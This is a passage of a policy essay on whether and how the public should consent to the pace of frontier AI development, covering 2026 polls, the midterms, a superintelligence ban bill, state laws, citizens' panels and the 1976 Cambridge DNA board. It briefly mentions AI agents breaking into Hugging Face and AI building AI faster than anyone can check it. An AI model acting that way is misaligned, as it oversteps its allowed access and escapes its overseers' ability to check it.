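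Consent to each capability threshold would involve fewer and more meaningful decisions. For example, people don't need to read test reports to debate whether AI systems should be allowed to build their successors without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would let a qualified agency choose the thresholds under a federal law, and individual states could demand more.

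The broadest option is for the public to approve the whole system of rules: who decides, how much risk is acceptable, and how citizens can replace the decision-makers. A legislature can do this once and revise the rules later, but an old law may authorise things nobody imagined when it passed. Together, the four arguments support approving the system of rules in general and holding separate votes on the few irreversible steps.

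Requiring unanimity would come closest to getting everyone's consent, but it is unworkable even in a small town. If each of 10,000 people independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about one in 22,000. A majority can reach a decision but may impose serious risks on everyone else. Elected representatives have time to study the evidence and negotiate protections for minorities, and voters can remove them, although companies can lobby them.

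### Whether voters know enough

Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, because a single vote almost never changes the result. He thinks citizens can rightly object when an incompetent electorate makes high-stakes decisions for them, just as a defendant could if the jurors who convicted him had ignored the evidence. AI policy seems especially hard for voters, because the evidence is technical and goes out of date within months.

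Hélène Landemore defends the opposite view in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that large, varied groups can make better decisions than a few experts because their members approach problems differently and make different mistakes. Part of her case is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of 1,001 voters will choose correctly about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

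The theorem also implies that if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,001 will be right about 2% of the time. Voters who get their news from the same places also tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the theorem's assumption that they judge independently. Brennan raises objections of this kind, and he and Landemore debated the matter at length in *Debating Democracy* (2021). The theorem cannot show whether voters would choose well about AI, because nobody knows whether their chance of being right would be above or below 50%.

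A better reply to Brennan is that voters don't need to answer technical questions. They need to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster progress, and evaluators' expertise cannot settle that. Brennan's jury comparison also counts against the companies, because a defendant could object just as strongly to a knowledgeable juror who would profit from a conviction as to an ignorant one. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. Voters' ignorance is a good reason to give detailed decisions to experts with a public mandate, but it hardly justifies leaving them with the companies.

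### Which public decides

Most leading AI companies are American, so a vote in the United States would affect billions of people who could not take part in it. A worldwide process would meet resistance in both the United States and China. The Blaze column objects that foreign officials could limit what Americans may build and say. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposed slowdown an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

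Goodin suggested two substitutes for giving everyone affected a vote: limit what a country may decide alone when outsiders bear the consequences, or make it compensate them. Compensation can make up for lost income but not for extinction, so only limits would help with the most serious risks. Belfield argues that a joint project between the United States and its allies could have more legitimacy than one run by a company or a single state. Such a project would still exclude most of the world, including China and India.

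A national vote can still restrain the companies in that country, even though its voters cannot consent on behalf of foreigners. A vote to slow down makes foreigners wait longer for the benefits of AI, while a vote to speed up exposes them to more danger without their consent.

People who are not yet born cannot vote on any lasting decision that will affect them, and governments have tried to compensate by appointing someone to speak for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not veto their decisions. Nobody can ask future people whether they would prefer more caution or earlier cures, but they do have an interest in existing and in being able to change course. This is another reason to require a larger majority before an irreversible step.

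### Patients who cannot wait

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People with such diseases could die because a healthy majority preferred to be careful. A law that stops a company from developing a cure interferes with both the company and any patient who wants to take it, and the patient never agreed to the law. Supporters of consent therefore cannot answer that the majority is merely failing to help these patients.

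One reply is that the prospect of a cure does not entitle anyone to expose others to a serious risk. Drug regulators already make some patients wait while companies test new medicines, even though those medicines mostly endanger people who choose to take them. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to the risk. This argument justifies some delay, but not every delay. A majority that will never need the treatment may think too little about those who will. A fair process should therefore give patients a voice, allow medical research to continue with existing models, and require the majority to justify any extension of the delay.

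### Continuing without a vote

When companies press ahead with AI development, they already make a choice for everyone. Lazar and Pascal say democracies are choosing "passively, by default", and they cite human cloning as evidence that societies can hold back a technology if they want to. Someone will decide the pace with or without a vote, so the lack of a vote is no reason to leave the decision to companies.

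Opponents can reply that people in a free country do not need permission to do what the law allows, and that elected governments could have intervened. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed. That gives the companies' present course some democratic backing, because voters elected Trump and can vote against his party. But they elected him in 2024, mostly for other reasons and long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Refusing to slow the companies is also different from passing a law that defines what they may do and how much risk they may impose.

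### What company leaders concede

Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI accept that they should not make all these decisions. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. The same month he told CBS that he could imagine a combination of elected governments jointly governing the technology in some form, though it would take years to arrange. On 30 November, OpenAI said that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Altman added that society would have to do so soon, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

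These statements offer the public less than they seem to. People could have a say in how AI is used without having one in whether companies build it, and OpenAI's question presupposes that superintelligence will exceed human intelligence by some amount. The Obsolete post argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. It dismisses an earlier exercise, in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the written principles for Claude, as little more than market research, because Anthropic could use or ignore the results. Amodei has also said that legislatures are so slow that he would not yet give them a role in writing those principles. His November essay went further and asked for binding legislation, but no company has promised to stop if the public votes against continuing.

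### Who has the power to refuse

Consent means little if nobody can act on a refusal. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI seizing it, until nobody is in a position to refuse. Companies build the systems and outside evaluators check them, but hardly anyone outside the companies can stop them. Investors mostly reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no frontier company that has said who outside the company could stop it.

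They want each company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested. They also say a company that has never stopped anything should admit it.

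The third question is about time. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took about two months to understand the first warning signs, so even someone with full authority to halt the work would have had no reason to do so. The paper therefore calls for companies to publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

Three of the four writers work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose, and they do not claim that their measures are proven. For now, they ask only that companies publish the answers. They would then add contracts that let an outside supervisor stop certain actions. Laws would follow, because a company could withdraw from a contract when it mattered most. They do not call for a slower pace or a public vote. Their supervisor could enforce the public's decision to stop a training run, but without a public mandate,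 the supervisor would be another unelected person deciding for everyone.

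## How the public can decide: polls, elections, laws and citizens' panels

An outside supervisor who can stop a training run needs instructions from the public. Polls are the fastest way to get them, but they bind nobody. Elections and laws can bind companies but take months or years. Panels of ordinary citizens, who study a question before answering it, usually only give advice.

### Opinion polls

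In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Overall, 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought it was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the overall majority. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The Republican majority is less certain because the margin of error is wider for part of a sample.

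The same respondents did not agree on which party to trust with AI. While 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, 39% trusted neither. Two-thirds disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

"Too fast" can also mean several things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that he worried most about job losses, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks running around the clock. A pause on frontier training might do little for him, because self-driving trucks already exist and his concern is their adoption. The question also doesn't measure how much slower people want AI to go, or for how long.

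Other polls found similar majorities with different questions. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). Only 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a slight majority who said "faster than expected". People can welcome progress that surprises them, so that answer doesn't necessarily mean they think AI is moving too fast.

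Polls on AI development are more useful when their questions mention the possible downsides of slowing down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question gave a benefit for each choice but didn't mention that America might lose its lead by being careful. The polling firm Change Research included that risk in its question, and a majority still chose stricter rules, according to its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

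CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or is already far enough behind. Americans differ over how much the lead matters. In June, 43% told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

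Support for a ban can shrink when people have another option. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered standards as an alternative, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. The survey also found support for a conditional halt rather than a permanent ban, with 82% of likely voters saying companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

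Poll results also conflict on how concern varies with age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, but the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The difference may come from the questions or from the samples, since one poll covered all adults and the other only likely voters. Politicians can't tell from these polls whether young people favour a slowdown.

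Americans are also unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students in China considered misaligned AI a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics. Students are not a representative sample of the Chinese public, but the result is a reason not to treat American polls as the world's opinion.

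### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, Franzen reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

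Even so, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide the election outside some local races. Someone can care about AI and still vote mainly on other grounds. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) attributes the Democratic victories to anger about prices and corruption as well as economic policy. A vote for Congress combines all these issues in one choice, so the totals don't show how many people voted for slower AI.

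Some winners claimed a mandate anyway. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the new House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres, a much narrower promise than slowing frontier research.

Two funding networks with ties to AI companies tried to influence who won. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies, because it backed many candidates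 in safe seats. Some of its winners also favour regulation, including Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its largest beneficiaries, who called for "federal guardrails".

The election changed which laws can pass, whatever the voters meant. Hashim wrote the morning after that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On those projections, Democrats would fall 11 senators and 29 representatives short.

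Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it after a heavy election defeat. But Trump promised on election night to veto anything the Democrats passed, according to the news site Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress*.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar had already proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September with the support of several employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the then Republican Congress.

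The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

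The ban's scope would depend on how the law defines superintelligence. The press release describes it as AI that *exceeds* human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill's summary, as MeriTalk reports it, covers systems that *match or exceed* human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary's definition would ban weaker models than the press release's, and would also cover a model that reached the limit only after someone connected it to better software.

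The pause would last until the department was working, however long that took. New agencies take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened a year later. A president could shorten the pause by having the department approve weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the department's posts unfilled.

The AI Policy Institute's survey found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Its results suggest that the public might accept the bill's temporary pause more readily than its permanent ban. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January.

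### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress, though none of the best-known state bills limits the pace of AI development. California's first bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law on safety frameworks, which also requires large developers to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026.

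New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, introduced it in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI systems from providing psychotherapy, though therapists may use them for administrative work.

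The laws in California and New York give the public information that could support a decision about pace, and the Illinois ban slows adoption in one profession. A company can comply with all three while developing more capable models as fast as it likes.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in November. Bores, another sponsor, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future put $8 million towards defeating him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. An industry that can threaten a legislator's career may weaken a law before anyone votes on it. But spending alone cannot explain Bores's defeat, since Public First spent more than Leading the Future.

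The public seems content to let states regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute survey, half of voters would let states do so until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

### When the president and the majority disagree

Trump has refused to slow AI, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In June he had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

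On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. It also lets the companies set the pace of development.

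Both sides can claim to speak for the public. Trump's supporters can cite his election in 2024 and the veto that the Constitution gives him. They can also use Edmund Burke's argument, made to the voters of Bristol in 1774, that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort. On this view, a president who has seen secret intelligence about China's AI programme should rely on his own judgement rather than follow a poll of people who haven't seen it.

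His opponents can reply that voters gave a more recent verdict in the midterms and that pollsters ask about AI directly. But opinion on his policy was divided as recently as December 2025, when 45% of Americans told CBS News (2025) that his administration was focusing too much on promoting AI and 43% thought the amount was about right. A president might reasonably wait to see whether a new majority lasts before changing course.

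The Constitution lets a president veto a bill, but a veto doesn't mean the public consents to the result. If Congress passes a slowdown and Trump blocks it, development continues because no law stops it, even if most voters and legislators want one. As NDTV Profit points out, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. Under a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need permission to proceed, so the same obstacles would help keep the pause in place. What happens by default when politicians fail to agree may therefore matter more than how many people support each side.

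### Votes on data centres

On the same day, local voters made binding decisions on 41 data centre measures in 10 states and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government could approve large industrial projects. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports.

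Not all of these results were bans, although some headlines described them that way. Many measures apply only to large projects, often those that use more than 25 megawatts of power, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others are much stricter. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with more than three-quarters of the vote. One Kansas measure prohibits for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

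Data centres hold the chips that companies use to train and run models, so enough local limits could slow development. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. But companies can keep using the centres they have or build elsewhere, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A company short of new capacity could also serve fewer customers instead of slowing its research.

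These votes are poor evidence of what the public thinks about the pace of AI. Residents mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land, and only places where someone had proposed a ballot measure voted at all. Early in the year, a nationally representative survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. A town that wants slower AI may only have the power to decide what is built locally.

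### The November lawsuit

On 12 November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Congress had not imposed such a halt. The nonprofits argue that the companies are violating California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. They cite the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe.

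The public has some influence here because elected legislators wrote the law on business practices, but they weren't deciding whether to halt frontier AI when they voted for it. A judge would have to apply a general rule to a question of national policy, using evidence the parties chose to present. The judge could, however, compel companies to hand over documents that no pollster or city council could obtain.

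A court can grant a temporary order within weeks, but the case itself may take years to resolve. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. In a more recent case, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

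### Citizens' panels on AI

Poll respondents answer in seconds, often about things they have never considered. In a citizens' panel, a small group receives information, questions experts and discusses the issue before giving its views. Organisers usually choose members by lottery or select them to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions about AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They recruited samples meant to represent each country and surveyed participants before and after the discussions. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact, and generally more people thought so than before. Most would let chatbots remember past conversations as long as users knew about it. Meta chose the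 subject and could ignore the answers. The participants also discussed how chatbots should behave, not how fast companies should improve them.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether they would prefer an accurate AI system that nobody could explain or a less accurate one whose decisions could be explained. They favoured accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much in criminal justice and recruitment. A poll question about whether AI should be explainable would probably have missed that distinction.

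In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss the European Union's policy on AI. A panel that size can study a subject closely, but its views are an imprecise measure of public opinion. Even with perfect random selection, a view held by half the country could easily have the support of anywhere from 37% to 63% of the panel. People who agree to give up three weekends may also differ from those who refuse.

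Organisers can influence the outcome through their choice of experts and reading material. Meta's participants became more favourable to AI after learning about it. But when the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed Americans, those who knew most about AI were the most likely to consider its risks a good reason not to develop superhuman systems. Neither result shows what a neutral briefing would do, so a panel on the pace of AI development would need advocates of both speed and delay to approve its materials.

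### The Cambridge board of 1976

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once let a group of residents decide whether possibly dangerous research could go ahead. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the least risky work to P4 for the riskiest.

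Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old biology building. Several of its scientists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long been at odds with the university, called a public hearing on 23 June. He told the scientists not to use abbreviations, which he called "the alphabet", because most people in the room would not understand them.

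Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but on 7 July the city council called for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both universities complied, and less risky work continued. The city manager then appointed eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer, a former councillor and the owner of a heating-oil business.

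The board met for about 100 hours over several months. Members heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and held a mock trial in which opposing experts questioned each other, with the board as jury. The work took longer than the council had planned, so it extended the moratorium by another three months.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under stricter conditions than the national guidelines required. Laboratories would have to monitor their workers' health and test whether the organisms they used could survive outside. Each university's safety committee would include a member of the community, and a new city committee would oversee the research. The board also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could justify exposing the public to risks only if informed citizens were willing to accept them. The council made the recommendations law on 7 February,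 and the city became the first in the United States to regulate recombinant DNA research.

The board's decision held up well. The feared epidemics never came, and biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, where they knew the rules. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member and the author of *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), thought the process had shown that lay people could handle a technical dispute. It does show that eight people without specialist training could master the evidence well enough to write conditions that scientists could follow, but one success can't prove his broader conclusion, particularly since the research turned out to be safer than many had feared.

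The board had advantages that a panel on frontier AI would lack. National guidelines already defined the levels of risk, so the board had to decide only whether those guidelines were strict enough for Cambridge. The laboratories were in the city, and the council could act on the board's advice. But the board was less democratic than a modern citizens' panel, because a city official chose its members. Researchers outside Cambridge could carry on, so the city controlled its own exposure to the risk but not the pace of the field.

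### How long each channel takes

Anthropic finished three new models between July and October 2026, an average of one to two months apart. The table uses the slower rate of one model every two months.

| Channel | Example | Time | New models from one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | AP-NORC, from first interview to publication | 2 weeks | 0 |
| Citizens' board and city law | Cambridge, from moratorium to ordinance | 7 months | 3 |
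| State law | California's 2025 law, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year | 6 |
| State law | New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 months | 11 |
| Election | From one congressional election to the next | 2 years | 12 |

Only polls are fast enough to respond to a particular model, and they have no legal force. Elections, laws and citizens' panels are too slow unless they set rules that apply to models that don't exist yet, as New York's law will when it takes effect.

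Cambridge dealt with the delay by calling for a halt first. The council did so two weeks after its first hearing, long before anyone understood the risks, and the laboratories waited while the board deliberated. A law on frontier AI could similarly let an official order a short stop that would lapse unless elected representatives renewed it. The Cambridge halt cost little because it affected a few laboratories for seven months. Stopping a frontier company for that long would cost far more, so a mistaken order would do more damage.

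## The argument that institutions' capacity to adapt should set the pace

In 1976, the laboratories in Cambridge waited until the residents' board was ready to decide. The capacity rule would likewise make frontier AI developers wait until institutions can adapt, and the argument for it does not depend on AI being dangerous.

### Absorptive capacity in firms and societies

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the term "absorptive capacity" well known with a 1990 article about companies. They used it to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. That ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know. A company that employs chemists can understand a rival's discovery in chemistry and build on it, so spending on research helps a company use other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A company that stops investing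 in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer notices useful discoveries there.

Economists have asked similar questions about whole countries. In 1986 Moses Abramovitz used the idea of "social capability", which includes education and institutions, to help explain why some poorer countries caught up with the technological leaders and others did not. In 2008 Paola Criscuolo and Rajneesh Narula extended Cohen and Levinthal's theory from firms to countries.

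Cohen and Levinthal asked how much a firm could gain from new knowledge, whereas the capacity rule for AI concerns how much change an institution can take without failing at its job. The rule also has to account for how fast an institution can adapt. A court that could adapt to any technology within ten years still could not keep up with a technology that changed completely every year.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

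David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Nobody in 1910 could have foreseen how cars would reshape cities, and by 1970 millions of people lived where they could not get to work or the shops without one.

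Spreading a technology more slowly eases the Collingridge dilemma, because evidence of harm can build up before most people depend on the technology. Stopping it altogether does not ease the dilemma, since much of the evidence comes from use. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse. An office that followed his advice would keep enough trained staff to do its work without AI.

Writing rules early has its own drawback, as Amodei found with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, he said that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, almost all the effort is likely to go into items that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks are missed. A company can rewrite its policy more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

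Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for a related difficulty, which is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. For example, a 1986 American privacy law let the authorities obtain emails without a warrant if a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept messages on a provider's computers for that long. Congress left the rule in place long after people began storing years of private correspondence online.

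A slow legislature does not always cause harm. Lyria Bennett Moses, who studies law and technology, pointed out in 2007 that much new technology needs no new law because general rules, such as those on fraud and negligence, already cover it. The pacing problem arises when people do something new that existing rules cover badly or not at all.

Amodei thinks AI will often create that situation. In his essay, he notes that Congress can take several years to act, whereas he thought AI might come to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He feared that the first government measures were already at least a year behind. In June he concluded that policy should move faster, but he did not ask for AI itself to slow down. He wanted mandatory testing modelled on aviation, as well as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, to slow job losses.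 He did call for slower development in September, mainly for safety reasons. People who favour the capacity rule can therefore cite his account of the problem, but he proposed a different remedy.

### Safe models that arrive too soon

A model that designs good new medicines, refuses to help with weapons and passes every safety test could still leave drug agencies with more applications than they can review. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" that process unless regulators change it.

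Other institutions could have similar trouble. A model that writes accurate legal claims for people who cannot afford a lawyer would improve access to justice, but judges would have many more claims to hear. Pupils would learn more with a model that explains mathematics well, but teachers could no longer tell from homework what their pupils had understood. Employers might replace junior staff with AI before finding another way to train senior staff.

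No test of a model alone can detect these problems, because they depend on how many people use the model and how well the institution copes. The capacity rule therefore measures institutions instead of models. This also means it cannot replace the safety rule, since a well-staffed court offers little protection against a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

An overloaded institution also does not always justify slowing AI development. For medicine, Amodei proposes speeding up approval instead, for instance by preparing regulators to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests once the predictions are reliable. Slowing AI would make patients wait longer for new treatments.

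### Adapting without slowing down

The closest work on whole societies treats adaptation as a supplement to controls on AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. They compare it to building flood defences as well as cutting carbon emissions. In their main example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets:

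- The company can make the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping its employees' names and addresses private.
- It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who may see sensitive files.
- It can reduce the damage from a successful theft, for instance by storing false documents among the real ones.

None of these measures requires a less capable model. Bernardi and colleagues argue that societies will increasingly need them, because controls on developers get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and more groups can afford it. Controls can also block good uses. For example, if a company removes a model's knowledge of viruses, students and medical researchers can't get that information from it either.

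To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked and then repeat the cycle. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle, and they recommend that companies release frontier models in stages to give people more time. The cycle suggests a more definite version of the capacity rule, in which a company could widen access to a new capability only after the institutions most affected had dealt with the risks of the previous one. Bernardi and colleagues do not propose this rule, and following it could take a long time, since societies needed decades to act on the dangers of smoking even after people widely understood them.

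Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that governments should make better use of what she called "adaptation buffers". When a company first builds a model with a new capability, few others can afford to copy it. Costs then fall until many groups can. The buffer is the time in between, when defenders can prepare. For example, software companies could use a new model to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals have one like it.

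The buffer before others can afford to copy a model can be short. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, the cost of copying a $100 million model would fall to $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. The buffer could also end on the first day if someone stole the model.

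Slowing only the leading companies can make a buffer shorter. Suppose they would reach a capability in January and their rivals in October, which gives defenders nine months to work with the new model before the rivals have it. If the leaders wait until July and the rivals still reach it in October, defenders get only three months. A slowdown that includes the rivals would avoid this problem.

### A backlog at an office

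A hypothetical office illustrates how slowing AI compares with building capacity. The office receives 100 cases a month and clears 100. AI then makes cases easier to file, so arrivals double every four months: 100 a month for the first four months, 200 for the next four and 400 for the last four. Over the year, 2,800 cases arrive and the office clears 1,200, leaving a backlog of 1,600 cases, or 16 months' work.

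If AI improved more slowly and arrivals doubled only every eight months, 400 cases would be waiting at the end of the year, or four months' work. The office could also keep the wait to four months without any slowdown by doubling its capacity from the start, because it would have 800 cases waiting but could clear 200 a month.

| Arrivals double every | Cases the office can clear each month | Backlog after one year | Backlog after two years |
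|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100 | 16 months' work | 228 months' work |
| 8 months | 100 | 4 months' work | 32 months' work |
| 4 months | 200 | 4 months' work | 104 months' work |
| 8 months | 200 | None | 8 months' work |

Slowing AI and building capacity are therefore partial substitutes, but they are equally effective only for the first year. Doubling capacity once lets the office keep up for four more months, the time arrivals take to double. After that, the office has to keep expanding as fast as arrivals grow, whereas slower AI gives it longer to prepare for every doubling.

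Even stopping AI progress would not clear the backlog. If arrivals stayed at 400 a month after the first year, the original office would fall another 300 cases behind every month. It would have to use the pause to hire staff or change its procedures.

The office might also use AI. If AI helped its staff clear cases as much as it helped the public file them, no backlog would form, and slowing AI would hold back the office too. But courts and regulators usually have to show that a new tool is fair and accurate before they rely on it, while people filing cases can use it right away. This delay is the strongest reason to expect a backlog.

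### Slowing automation with a temporary tax

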